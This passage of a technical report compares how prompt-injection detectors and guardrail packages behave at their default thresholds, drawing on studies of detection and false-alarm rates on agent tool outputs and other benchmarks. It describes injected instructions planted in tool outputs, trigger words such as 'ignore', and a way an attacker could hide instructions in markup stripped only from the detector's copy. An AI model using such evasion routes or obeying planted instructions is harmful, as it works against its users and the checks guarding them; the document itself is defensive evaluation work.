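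Beller and colleagues also assumed that a developer had reconfigured a rule if the developer's own file included it, even if the rule was already on by default. At most 5.7% of any tool's files counted as changed only because of that assumption. The same assumption could badly distort a study of guardrails, because a line such as `threshold=0.5` in a deployer's code looks like a decision, but the deployer may have copied it from Protect AI's usage example.

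Surveys of people who use security scanners, which search code for vulnerabilities, avoid the missing-file problem. For *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2024), Bennett, Hall and colleagues recruited developers almost entirely through a paid survey service and screened out those who claimed to use tools that don't exist. Of the 164 scanner users who answered the question, 89 (54%) had not configured their tools' rules. Only 6 of the 32 people with less than a year's experience had configured rules, compared with 57 of the 106 with one to five years.

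Those who did configure their scanners mostly wanted to find more vulnerabilities, which fifty ranked as their main reason. Seven ranked reducing the number of warnings first. If guardrail deployers have the same priorities, a maintainer who keeps raising thresholds to reduce false positives is moving the defaults away from what users who configure their guardrails want.

Piskachev, Becker and Bodden (2023), in *Can the configuration of static analyses make resolving security vulnerabilities more effective?*, found that a higher share of a smaller group, 30 of 40 participants, said they did not configure security scanners. Only 24 used such tools in their everyday work, so some of the 30 may have had nothing to configure. Thirteen said they weren't allowed to change the settings. On average, a quarter of the participants didn't understand a given option in two commercial scanners.

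Piskachev and colleagues also ran an experiment. Half the participants could choose which rules to run and which parts of a program to scan, while the other half got a single scan with the default settings. Each person then had 15 minutes to judge whether the scanner's findings were real. The group that could configure the scanner judged 76% correctly, and the default group 61%. Three people in the first group selected everything and got 14 of 24 right, or 58%. This is decent evidence that configuring a scanner helps people judge its findings, but it doesn't show that the scanner itself found more vulnerabilities.

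### What carries over to guardrails

In the surveys, about half to three quarters of users don't configure, but an earlier survey cited by Bennett and colleagues found that only 16% never did. The share evidently depends on who is asked and what counts as configuring, so none of these figures can substitute for the missing figure on guardrails.

Two differences suggest that deployers change guardrail thresholds even less often than developers change scanner rules. First, a developer sees every warning from a code scanner and can look at the line it refers to, whereas a guardrail's false alarm is usually encountered by a customer. Second, a developer can decide whether to turn off a rule by reading its description, but a deployer can't tell from a description whether a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 is better for their traffic.

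Other differences suggest the opposite. Most guardrail packages run no scanners until the deployer names some, so nearly every deployer makes at least one choice, even if only by copying an example. A prompt-injection scanner also has only a handful of settings, so its threshold is much easier to find than one of Storage-A's 412 settings.

My best guess from all this would be that deployers choose their scanners once, rarely return to the file, and seldom touch the threshold.

 

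### Whose 0.5 is it?

A deployer who keeps a default may be keeping a number that passed through several hands. Each wrapper or gateway can keep the detector's threshold, replace it or change what happens around it:

| Product and check | Detector | Threshold | After a hit | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, Red Hat's example | Protect AI's second DeBERTa detector | 0.5, in the example | Blocks | 0.23 (September 2026) |
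| any-guardrail, Prompt Guard 2 | Meta's 86-million-parameter model | The likelier class, in effect 0.5 | Returns a verdict | Undated documentation |
| any-guardrail, OpenAI moderation | `omni-moderation-latest` | 0.5, added to OpenAI's own verdict | Returns a verdict | Undated documentation |
| F5 AI Gateway, Prompt Guard | "Built with Llama", model not named | 0.5 by default, 0.95 in the example | Rejects or tags, depending on a setting | Undated documentation |
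| Mend, jailbreak | Local model, not named | 0.5 | Enforcement suppressed | Undated documentation |
| Mend, prompt injection | Local classifier, not named | 0.6 | Enforcement suppressed | Undated documentation |

The first row is the clearest case of inheritance. Red Hat contributed a rail to NeMo Guardrails 0.23 that can run Hugging Face classifiers. Its tutorial for the rail loads Protect AI's injection detector and sets the threshold to 0.5, the same value as in LLM Guard's usage example. Red Hat may have copied the number or used the usual boundary between two classes. A deployer who follows the tutorial gets a current release of NeMo Guardrails with a detector that Protect AI no longer maintains.

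In Red Hat's test on 13 prompts, the configuration caught six of the seven attacks and passed all six harmless prompts, four of which a set of text patterns had wrongly blocked. The test shows fairly well that the classifier beats the patterns on those prompts, but it gives little evidence about the threshold. With no false alarms on six harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence).

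Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail keeps the boundary that comes with *Prompt Guard 2* and loads the larger, multilingual version unless the deployer asks for the smaller one. But it adds its own rule to OpenAI's moderation model, which looks for harmful content rather than injections. According to *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage*, a text fails if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds 0.5. A text that scores 0.6 therefore fails even if OpenAI doesn't flag it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would let that text through, but a text that OpenAI flags fails at any threshold.

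By default, this wrapper also uses whichever moderation model OpenAI currently labels "latest", so the scores can change while the 0.5 threshold stays fixed. A deployer can prevent that by specifying a dated version of the model.

### F5 and Mend

F5's AI Gateway sits between applications and the models they call. F5's *Prompt Guard* describes an experimental check that is off until the customer enables it, and F5 warns against using it in production. The check's name and "Built with Llama" notice suggest that it uses one of Meta's PromptGuard classifiers, but F5 doesn't say which. The version matters because the second caught far more attacks than the first in Meta's own tests.

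The default threshold is 0.5, but F5's sample configuration sets it to 0.95. F5 also gives a sample result in which a detected attack scores 0.64. A customer who copied the sample configuration would miss that attack, which the default would catch.

F5 has also changed how the detector processes long texts. Its gateway splits them into 512-token chunks, each overlapping the next by half, so that an attack on the boundary between two chunks appears whole in one of them. A document of 5,120 tokens becomes 19 chunks, compared with 10 without overlap. LLM Guard truncates long prompts at the detector's limit, so the two products would give different results on a long document even with the same detector and threshold.

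Mend's package checks for jailbreaks and prompt injection on the deployer's own machine. The default threshold is 0.5 for jailbreaks and 0.6 for prompt injection. Both checks suppress enforcement by default, so a deployer who writes the shortest valid configuration gets checks that detect attacks but can't block them. The sample configurations for both checks turn enforcement on, so a deployer who copies one gets a check that can block.

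Mend's package resembles OpenAI's. Both use a configuration file divided into stages, a check named "Jailbreak" and a setting called `confidence_threshold`, and both let traffic through when a check breaks. Mend may have started from OpenAI's code or only copied a familiar format. Its descriptions of the two checks don't show which, but a copyright notice in the source code might. If Mend did start from OpenAI's code, it has replaced the parts that matter most here. OpenAI's jailbreak check gets a confidence score from a language model and blocks by default, while Mend's uses a local classifier and doesn't block by default.

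### What a later layer can't undo

A deployer can only adjust what the layer below passes on. When F5's gateway is set to tag attacks instead of rejecting them, it adds the score only to prompts it detects as attacks. If the developers of an application behind the gateway wanted to review every prompt scoring above 0.3, someone would have to lower the gateway's threshold, because the application would not receive scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

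Mend's results contain a true-or-false verdict and the time the check took, but no score, so a deployer who wants to compare thresholds has to run the saved messages again at each value.

The person who would have to change the defaults may also work in another department. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* reports that Microsoft maintains shared guard lists for all its products, which saves teams from setting up their own. A product team in such a company inherits the company's defaults as well as the maintainer's. The team's own code may contain no guardrail settings, even though someone outside the team carefully chose the ones it uses.

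### Good reasons to leave a default alone

Changing a threshold sensibly takes data that most deployers don't have. Estimating a detection rate to within ten percentage points can take nearly 100 known attacks. If one message in a thousand is an attack, staff would have to read and label nearly 100,000 messages to find that many. Deployers can write test attacks instead, but those may not resemble the real ones.

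A deployer who has no such data and finds no error rates in the documentation can reasonably trust the maintainer, because the maintainer has at least seen the detector's scores on some attacks. A deployer who moves the threshold because of two false alarms may make things worse.

Sometimes the default also suits the application. Suppose a shop runs its scanner on 1,000 customer messages at the default threshold of 0.5, finds two false alarms and accepts them. Its configuration file will look the same as that of a shop that never checked. A study of public repositories would count both as keeping the default, and researchers would have to ask the shops to find out which one had chosen it deliberately.

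## How many attacks and how many harmless inputs do the defaults stop?

A deployer who keeps a default without testing it is relying on other people's tests, whose results vary widely. In those tests, Protect AI's second injection detector, which LLM Guard's scanner uses, has caught from 4% to nearly 100% of attacks and flagged from under 1% to 67% of harmless texts. Much of the variation comes from the kind of text tested.

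The most useful test for agents is in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, an October 2026 preprint in which Liu ran fifteen open detectors on the text that an agent's tools return to it.

### Tool outputs known to be harmless

Liu measured false-positive rates on tool outputs in which nobody had planted an attack, so every alarm was false. The outputs came from two benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and Slack messages, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu could make the calls in order and record the outputs without running a language model. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

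To create attacks, Liu inserted text where an outsider could write, such as the description of a calendar event, then repeated the same calls and counted any output that changed as injected. Liu had first searched for the attack's exact wording, but AgentDojo re-wraps long text, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. This would have counted correct detections as false positives.

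Liu ran each detector as its developer documents, at the default threshold of 0.5, and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The table shows the share of harmless material that each detector flagged:

| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
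| PromptGuard, first version | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| Protect AI, second version | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Protect AI, second version, small | 1.6% | 12.1% | 34.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Protect AI, first version | 0.3% | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
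| TestSavant | 3.8% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Sentinel v2 | 17.2% | 2.1% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Protect AI's detector would make most of these agents unusable, while Meta's PromptGuard 2, the classifier in LlamaFirewall, would barely affect them. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 flagged two of the 339 AgentDojo outputs and none of the 1,533 from τ-bench.

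The small edition of Protect AI's detector also raised far fewer false alarms than the full one. If the lighter models in LLM Guard's server include this edition, a deployer who switches from the server to the Python library for better accuracy could get many more false alarms on tool outputs.

Protect AI's detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so testing it on ordinary prose wouldn't have revealed its many false alarms on tool outputs. The two Sentinel models, by contrast, raised many false alarms on ordinary text and few on tool outputs.

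The results from one agent benchmark are a better guide to the other. Liu reports a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of false-positive rates, which means that about five in six pairs of detectors rank in the same order on both. The rates themselves can still differ a lot. Prismor's went from 6.5% to 46.2%, so a deployer can't use a figure from the table to predict the rate for a different set of tools.

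### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

An agent reads several outputs in the course of a task, and one false alarm may be enough to spoil it. AgentDojo's tasks have 339 ÷ 97, or about 3.5, outputs each. If false alarms were independent and every task had the average number of outputs, the share of harmless tasks blocked by Protect AI's detector would be

1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5 = 71%.

Liu measured 69.1%, or 67 of the 97 tasks, with a 95% interval of 60% to 78%.

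This match is closer than a deployer should expect, since the same calculation overestimated the share in two other tests. On τ-bench, with about 2.3 outputs per task, it predicts 92%, but the measured share was 80.3%. For PIGuard on AgentDojo, it predicts 71%, but the measured share was 59.8%.

The formula's estimate is too high partly because false alarms are correlated, as they are between scanners, and partly because tasks differ in length. Suppose half the tasks had one output and half had six, for the same average of 3.5. With a 30.1% chance of a false alarm on each output, the detector would block 30% of the short tasks and 88% of the long ones, or 59% overall.

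In Liu's count, "blocked" can mean that the application stops the task or that it only drops the flagged output. The price-comparing agent could still compare prices without one page, but an agent that has just changed a password needs the tool's output to confirm that the change worked. In one AgentDojo banking task, PIGuard gives a score of 1.00 to a tool message that says only "Password updated."

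*AgentDojo* (2024) tested a Protect AI detector by running it on every tool output and stopping the agent at any alarm. The paper concluded that the detector had too many false positives and significantly reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed.

*AutoDojo* (2026) reports larger losses on another benchmark, AgentDyn. Without attacks or defences, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks. It completed 25.0% with PIGuard filtering the tool outputs and 1.7% with Protect AI's detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 36.7% to 5.0% with PIGuard and 1.7% with Protect AI's detector. If false alarms were independent and occurred at Liu's rate of 30.1% per output, tasks with about nine outputs each would show a drop as large as GPT-4o-mini's with Protect AI's detector. This comparison is rough because the threshold and the tools may have differed.

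### What the same threshold catches

Liu gives detection rates at a threshold of 0.5 for two of the fifteen detectors. On AgentDojo outputs containing one of three standard attacks, Protect AI's detector caught 58.6% and PIGuard caught 73.1%. These rates overstate how well the detectors recognise attacks, because the detectors often flag the same outputs when there is no attack.

Liu's counts can be used to work out how often Protect AI's detector flagged clean outputs where an attacker could have written something but hadn't. Each attack was run through the same 339 outputs, changing 144 and leaving the other 195 as they were. The detector flagged 102 of the 339 clean outputs. Only 39 of those were among the 195, so the other 63 must have been among the 144 where an attacker could have written something.

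| AgentDojo outputs | Protect AI flags | PIGuard flags |
|---|---|---|
| The 195 that the attacks don't reach | 20% | 20% |
| The 144 that the attacks reach, before any attack | 44% | 42% |
| The same 144, with an attack inserted | 58.6% | 73.1% |

Protect AI's scanner stops 44% of harmless tool outputs. Inserting an attack into outputs from the same tool calls raises that rate by only about 15 percentage points, so as many as three quarters of the attacks it stops could be in outputs that it would have stopped anyway.

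Liu doesn't report PromptGuard 2's detection rate at 0.5, but the larger version can't have caught more than 57.9% of the injections. It caught that share at the threshold that produces 1% false positives. It flagged no harmless τ-bench outputs at 0.5, so that threshold must be below 0.5, and raising it to 0.5 can't catch more injections. An agent using this version at 0.5 would therefore have few interruptions but would read at least 42% of the injected outputs in that test.

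Liu also tried two general-purpose models as judges, giving them the user's request along with the tool output. On AgentDojo, at a threshold of 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B caught 77.5% of attacks with 6.7% false positives, and Llama-3.1-8B caught 87.0% with 11.8% false positives. Both caught more attacks and had fewer false positives than Protect AI's detector and PIGuard. This gives some support to the approach in OpenAI's prompt-injection check, which also considers the user's request, but OpenAI's check uses a different prompt and model.

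The judges did much worse on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. Each caught about one attack in six. Liu asked the judges whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. Many BIPIA attacks instead change how the assistant answers, for example by making it reply in code. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of those attacks when Liu held its false positives to 1%.

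### Detection with false positives held to 1%

For a fairer comparison, Liu moved each detector's threshold to the point where it flagged 1% of the harmless texts. A deployer who changes nothing does not get these detection rates:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, second version | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
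| PromptGuard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Protect AI's detection rate on AgentDojo drops from 58.6% to 0.5%, so nearly every attack it catches at the default scores no higher than some harmless outputs. PromptGuard 2 keeps most of its detection rate, but its 69.4% is well below the 97.5% that Chennabasappa and colleagues measured on Meta's own English prompts at the same false-positive rate.

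A detector's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. About half the pairs of detectors fall in the same order on BIPIA and AgentDojo, which is what chance would produce. PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo.

Liu attributes this to the form of the training data. PIGuard's published training set contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These do not include any of the attacks Liu used for the main BIPIA result, but Liu's attacks came from the same generator and were embedded in the same kinds of emails and tables.

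PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench's product names, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with those attacks and 55.8% of the outputs with the other nine, so training on the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Nine attacks is a small number, but the result fits with the success of Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attacks in the agent-related part of Horizon-Labs's training data.

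This explanation is plausible, but Liu could check it against the training data of only two detectors. The developers of the other thirteen haven't published enough.

### Formatting and trigger words

Some false alarms come from how a tool formats its output. AgentDojo returns records in YAML, which puts a label, called a key, before each value. When Liu removed the keys and gave PIGuard only the values, its false-positive rate on AgentDojo outputs fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. Its detection rate stayed about the same, at 74.3% compared with 73.1%. The threshold was 0.5 both times.

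Removing markup such as HTML tables, badges and links from README files (the introductory pages of software projects) had a similar effect. It cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6% and Protect AI's from 9.8% to 4.2%. Sheltron lets the application declare where a text came from. Labelling τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false-positive rate on them from 85.6% to 4.4%.

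A deployer can make these changes without adjusting the threshold, but they don't make a weak detector good. With the keys removed and false positives held to 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks and Protect AI's detector 13.2%. If the deployer cleans only the copy that the detector reads and the agent still gets the original page, an attacker can also hide instructions in the part that the deployer removed.

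Individual words also cause false alarms. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, called this "over-defense" and built a test set, NotInject, to measure it. (This is Xiaogeng Liu, not the Liu who wrote the 2026 preprint.) They found words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore", and had a language model write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. After checking by hand, they had 339 prompts.

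Protect AI's second detector flagged 43% of these prompts. Meta's first PromptGuard flagged 99%, so it was treating the words themselves as attacks. Li and Liu's own detector, since renamed PIGuard, flagged 13%. They had trained it on extra harmless sentences full of words that an earlier version had wrongly flagged. The same language model wrote those sentences and the test prompts, which may have made the test easier for PIGuard than for the other detectors.

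PIGuard was designed to reduce false alarms, but in a later test on AgentDojo it still flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs.

### Meta's first PromptGuard

In an older test, *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) ran Meta's first PromptGuard at a threshold of 0.5 on about 24,000 texts, a mixture of chat messages and the longer prompts that applications assemble from instructions and data. The attacks included simple additions such as a request to ignore the previous instruction.

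The last two columns below apply their rates to the invented application with 100 attacks among 100,000 messages:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% | 23 | about 2,900 |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% | 17 | about 1,800 |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% | 13 | about 1,030 |

At the default threshold, staff would get about 127 false alarms for each attack caught. Raising the threshold to 0.99988 would still leave about 80 per attack caught. Meta had reported detecting 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on its own data.

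Jacob and colleagues doubted that any model provider would accept blocking 3% of harmless use. Meta has since replaced this detector with PromptGuard 2, so these rates apply only to deployers who have not upgraded.

### Tests of whole packages

Liu and Jacob and colleagues tested detectors in isolation. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, tested LLM Guard itself, along with other packages and hosted services available in the summer of 2024. They wrote or generated 379 attacks and 121 harmless prompts for four imaginary applications, including a translator and a banking assistant. They ran these prompts alone and then with each application's system prompt in front. They also used a public set of 662 prompts from the company Deepset.

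Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate:

| Tool | Prompt alone | With system prompt | Deepset's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 60.4% / 12.3% | 56.2% / 36.3% | 41.4% / 1.0% |
| Vigil | 51.6% / 9.0% | 41.6% / 4.1% | 45.2% / 1.2% |
| Rebuff | 84.0% / 68.0% | Timed out | 75.6% / 28.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% / 5.7% | 70.9% / 14.0% | 70.7% / 0.7% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% / 6.6% | 48.0% / 7.4% | 38.9% / 0.0% |
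| GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge | 93.9% / 43.8% | 98.9% / 85.9% | 95.0% / 43.1% |

LLM Guard's false-positive rate tripled when its input included the system prompt, while its detection rate fell slightly. This is consistent with Protect AI's warning not to run its detector on system prompts. A deployer who passes the scanner the whole assembled prompt instead of only the user's message could have the same problem.

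The 12.3% rate for prompts alone comes from about 15 false alarms. Palit and Woods had written 30 of the harmless prompts with techniques borrowed from attacks, and all of the false alarms could have come from those 30. LLM Guard raised only about four false alarms on Deepset's 399 harmless prompts.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* describes its hardware and outside services but doesn't give thresholds or list the LLM Guard scanners used. Its results may therefore reflect the defaults, but readers can't be sure which settings produced them. The breakdown by type of attack also appears to contain an error. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 missed every handwritten attack when the system prompt was included, but a detection rate of 98.9% would mean only about four misses among all 379 attacks.

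For *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (November 2025), Mozilla.ai ran ten detectors through its any-guardrail library and used the library's pass-or-fail verdict, which for PIGuard amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The attacks were 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables from BIPIA, and the harmless texts were 11,248 prompts from a different collection, WildGuardMix.

Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard was effective and also permissive enough with harmless prompts. It published precision and detection rates but no false-positive rates, which follow from

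false-positive rate = attacks caught × (1 ÷ precision − 1) ÷ harmless texts.

PIGuard flagged about 26% of the harmless emails (10,800 × (1 ÷ 0.79 − 1) ÷ 11,248), which is too many to call it permissive. Its precision of 0.79 looked respectable because half the texts were attacks.

Mozilla.ai's test had no harmless emails or tables either, so a detector could have scored well by flagging anything that looked like an email. Liu's BIPIA test avoids this by using the original emails and tables as the harmless texts. PIGuard flagged only 0.2% of them and caught 92.6% of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5, but its developers had trained it on similar material.

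### One detector on different texts

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, provide another result for Protect AI's second detector. They tested it on 1,844 malicious prompts, mostly jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests, and 9,543 ordinary ones. Putting their result beside the others shows how far the rates depend on the test:

| Test | Attacks | Harmless texts | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
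|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's own | Injections | Prompts from unfamiliar datasets | 99.7% | about 9% |
| Zizzo and colleagues | Jailbreaks and harmful requests | Ordinary prompts | 21.7% | about 0.6% |
| Mozilla.ai | Injections in emails | Ordinary prompts | 58% | about 25% |
| Mozilla.ai | Injections in tables | Ordinary prompts | 4% | about 24% |
| Liu, BIPIA | Injections in emails, tables and code answers | The same texts without injections | 9.0% | 12.6% |
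| Liu, AgentDojo | Injections in tool outputs | Unaffected tool outputs | 58.6% | 20.0% |

Zizzo and colleagues measured a low detection rate partly because their test included jailbreaks, which Protect AI says the detector doesn't catch. The BIPIA result is harder to excuse because the detector flagged harmless texts more often than attacks, so it did worse than chance at telling them apart.

Zizzo and colleagues also tested an input check modelled on NeMo Guardrails. It caught 84.7% of the malicious prompts, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 36% of the harmless ones. They had rewritten NVIDIA's instructions to the judge, so these results don't measure the package's default.

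### How far the rates apply to an installed package

Liu's detection rates probably overstate how often the detectors would catch a determined attacker, because all the attacks came from public benchmarks and nobody adapted them to a particular detector. The false-positive rates depend on the simulated tools rather than the attacker. Removing a few labels can cut false positives by two thirds, so real web pages and long documents, which are messier than AgentDojo's records, could raise or lower these rates a lot.

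The study is also a preprint by a single author, who used the AI model Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text, so it may contain errors. In AgentDojo and AutoDojo, Protect AI's detector caused working agents to fail many harmless tasks, which supports the study's main result for that detector. PromptGuard 2's near-perfect record on harmless outputs doesn't yet have similar support.

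Deployers of LLM Guard and LlamaFirewall may also see different rates because Liu ran the detectors directly, at a threshold of 0.5. If the package's code sets a higher threshold, the scanner may flag fewer texts. The way the package divides long texts also affects the rates. LLM Guard's usual example scans only the user's message, so an application built from it would neither raise these false alarms on tool outputs nor catch any attacks in them.

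Liu has published the scripts that rebuild the test sets. A deployer can use them to run the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs through the installed scanner at its current threshold and count the false alarms.

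## Would a different threshold do better?

A deployer who gets too many false alarms will probably try raising the threshold first. That works if the threshold is too low. Suppose a detector scores a shop's ordinary messages between 0.1 and 0.6 and attacks between 0.7 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 causes false alarms, and raising it to 0.65 removes them all and still catches every attack.

Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.98 both to attacks and to customers' questions about how to override a delivery instruction. Any threshold that lets those questions through also lets the attacks through, so the deployer needs a better detector or more training for the current one. Protect AI's detector came close to this problem on the tool outputs in Liu's test, where it caught almost no attacks once Liu held false alarms to 1%.

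### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how much a new threshold can fix. Their main collection has 35,000 prompts, just over half of them injections. About half the attacks come from three public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini produced the rest by paraphrasing existing attacks. It also reworded most of the harmless prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations. They kept 3,918 prompts for the main test.

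The researchers also assembled 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, which they call "hard-benign". They took 872 of these from public collections of chats and instructions, keeping prompts that touch on security, system prompts or related topics. They wrote the other 600 for the test, in eight groups that include fiction, technical documentation and lessons on security. A second annotator checked 200 of the prompts without seeing the first annotator's labels, and the two agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

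Shire and Kim ran four existing detectors at their defaults. They then ran two of them again at the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a separate part of the main collection:

| Detector | Threshold | Attacks detected | Hard-benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, second version | 0.5 (default) | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| Protect AI, second version | 0.002 | 91.3% | 32.2% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.5 (default) | 94.4% | 80.4% |
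| DeBERTa-PI | 0.986 | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | Default | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Default | 42.0% | 18.0% |

Lowering the threshold for Protect AI's detector from 0.5 to 0.002 raises the detection rate by only 5.5 percentage points, while the share of hard-benign prompts flagged rises by 10.6 points. The published scores imply that the false-positive rate on the ordinary harmless prompts in the main test rises from about 4.6% to about 6.0%.

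Whether 0.002 is an improvement depends on how common attacks are. In the main test, where over half the prompts are attacks, the lower threshold catches about 114 more attacks and adds about 26 false alarms. At the same rates, in an application with 100 attacks among 100,000 messages, it would catch five or six more attacks and add about 1,400 false alarms. A threshold that maximises F1 on a balanced test set is therefore a poor choice for most deployers.

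PromptGuard 2 missed nearly two thirds of the attacks. Shire and Kim didn't try other thresholds because they treated it as giving only a verdict, but it also produces a probability, so a lower threshold might catch more. But according to its model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the detector labels a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Shire and Kim class 29% of their attacks as direct overrides. The others use methods such as role-play or a false context, so many of them may score too low for any sensible threshold to catch.

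### When no threshold is good enough

Shire and Kim also trained three detectors of their own on the benchmark's training data: a simple statistical model of words and word pairs, and two small transformers, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They found no threshold for any of the three that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the hard-benign prompts from public collections. The lowest false-positive rates with that F1 averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

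In one training run, DeBERTa gave 62.8% of all the hard-benign prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32.1% a score of 0.9 or more. Only about 5% scored in between, so DeBERTa flags between 32% and 37% of the prompts at any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9.

Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times, changing only the random seed. The thresholds with the highest validation F1 were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, yet the test F1 was about 0.988 each time. So few texts score in the middle of the scale that a handful of examples can determine which threshold comes out best, and the choice barely affects the results.

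The F1 requirement makes the finding look a little worse than it is, because an F1 of 0.95 needs a detection rate of at least 90.5% even with no false alarms. When Shire and Kim dropped the requirement and used the hard-benign labels to pick thresholds, they got DistilBERT's false-positive rate on the whole set down to 5%, with a detection rate of 78.9%. Some deployers would accept that, though they wouldn't have the labels needed to find the threshold.

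More training fixed part of the problem. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts full of security language to DeBERTa's training data. Its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the hard-benign prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A maintainer who wrote both the extra training examples and the test prompts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed. Shire and Kim didn't try adding training examples that resembled the public prompts, which might have worked better.

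### Why 21.6% is not a forecast

Protect AI's detector flagged 21.6% of the hard-benign prompts, but a deployer shouldn't expect that rate on ordinary messages, because Shire and Kim picked prompts that were likely to cause false alarms. The overall rate also depends on how many prompts they wrote themselves, since the detector flagged 41.0% of those and 8.3% of the prompts from public collections. If they had written 1,200 prompts instead of 600, and the detector had still flagged 41.0% of them, the overall rate would have been 27.2%.

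To estimate the rate in an application, a deployer needs to know what share of its harmless messages resemble the hard-benign prompts. Call that share *q*. Then

false-positive rate = q × F(hard) + (1 − q) × F(ordinary).

Shire and Kim's DeBERTa flags 31.4% of the hard-benign prompts from public collections and 1.2% of ordinary ones. If 1% of a delivery company's benign messages mention security or instructions as the hard-benign prompts do, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 1.5%, close to the rate for ordinary prompts alone. At a firm that teaches computer security, where the share might be 50%, the false-positive rate would be 16.3%.

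Both component rates are rough, too. GPT-4o-mini reworded the ordinary prompts, so they may be tidier than what customers type.

### Comparing detectors at the same cost

In their comparison of detectors, Chennabasappa and colleagues set each threshold to cost the agent 3% of its utility, meaning the share of tasks that it completes. They used published recordings of ten language models working through AgentDojo's 97 tasks, once without attacks and once with a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. The detectors read the user's messages and the tool outputs. If a detector flagged an attack-free run in which the agent had succeeded, that run counted as lost. If it flagged a run in which the attack had succeeded, the attack counted as prevented. Meta gives the results in the model card:

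| Detector | Attacks prevented at a 3% loss of utility |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 81.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (22M) | 78.4% |
| PromptGuard, first version | 67.6% |
| Protect AI | 22.2% |
| Deepset | 13.5% |
| LLM Warden | 12.9% |

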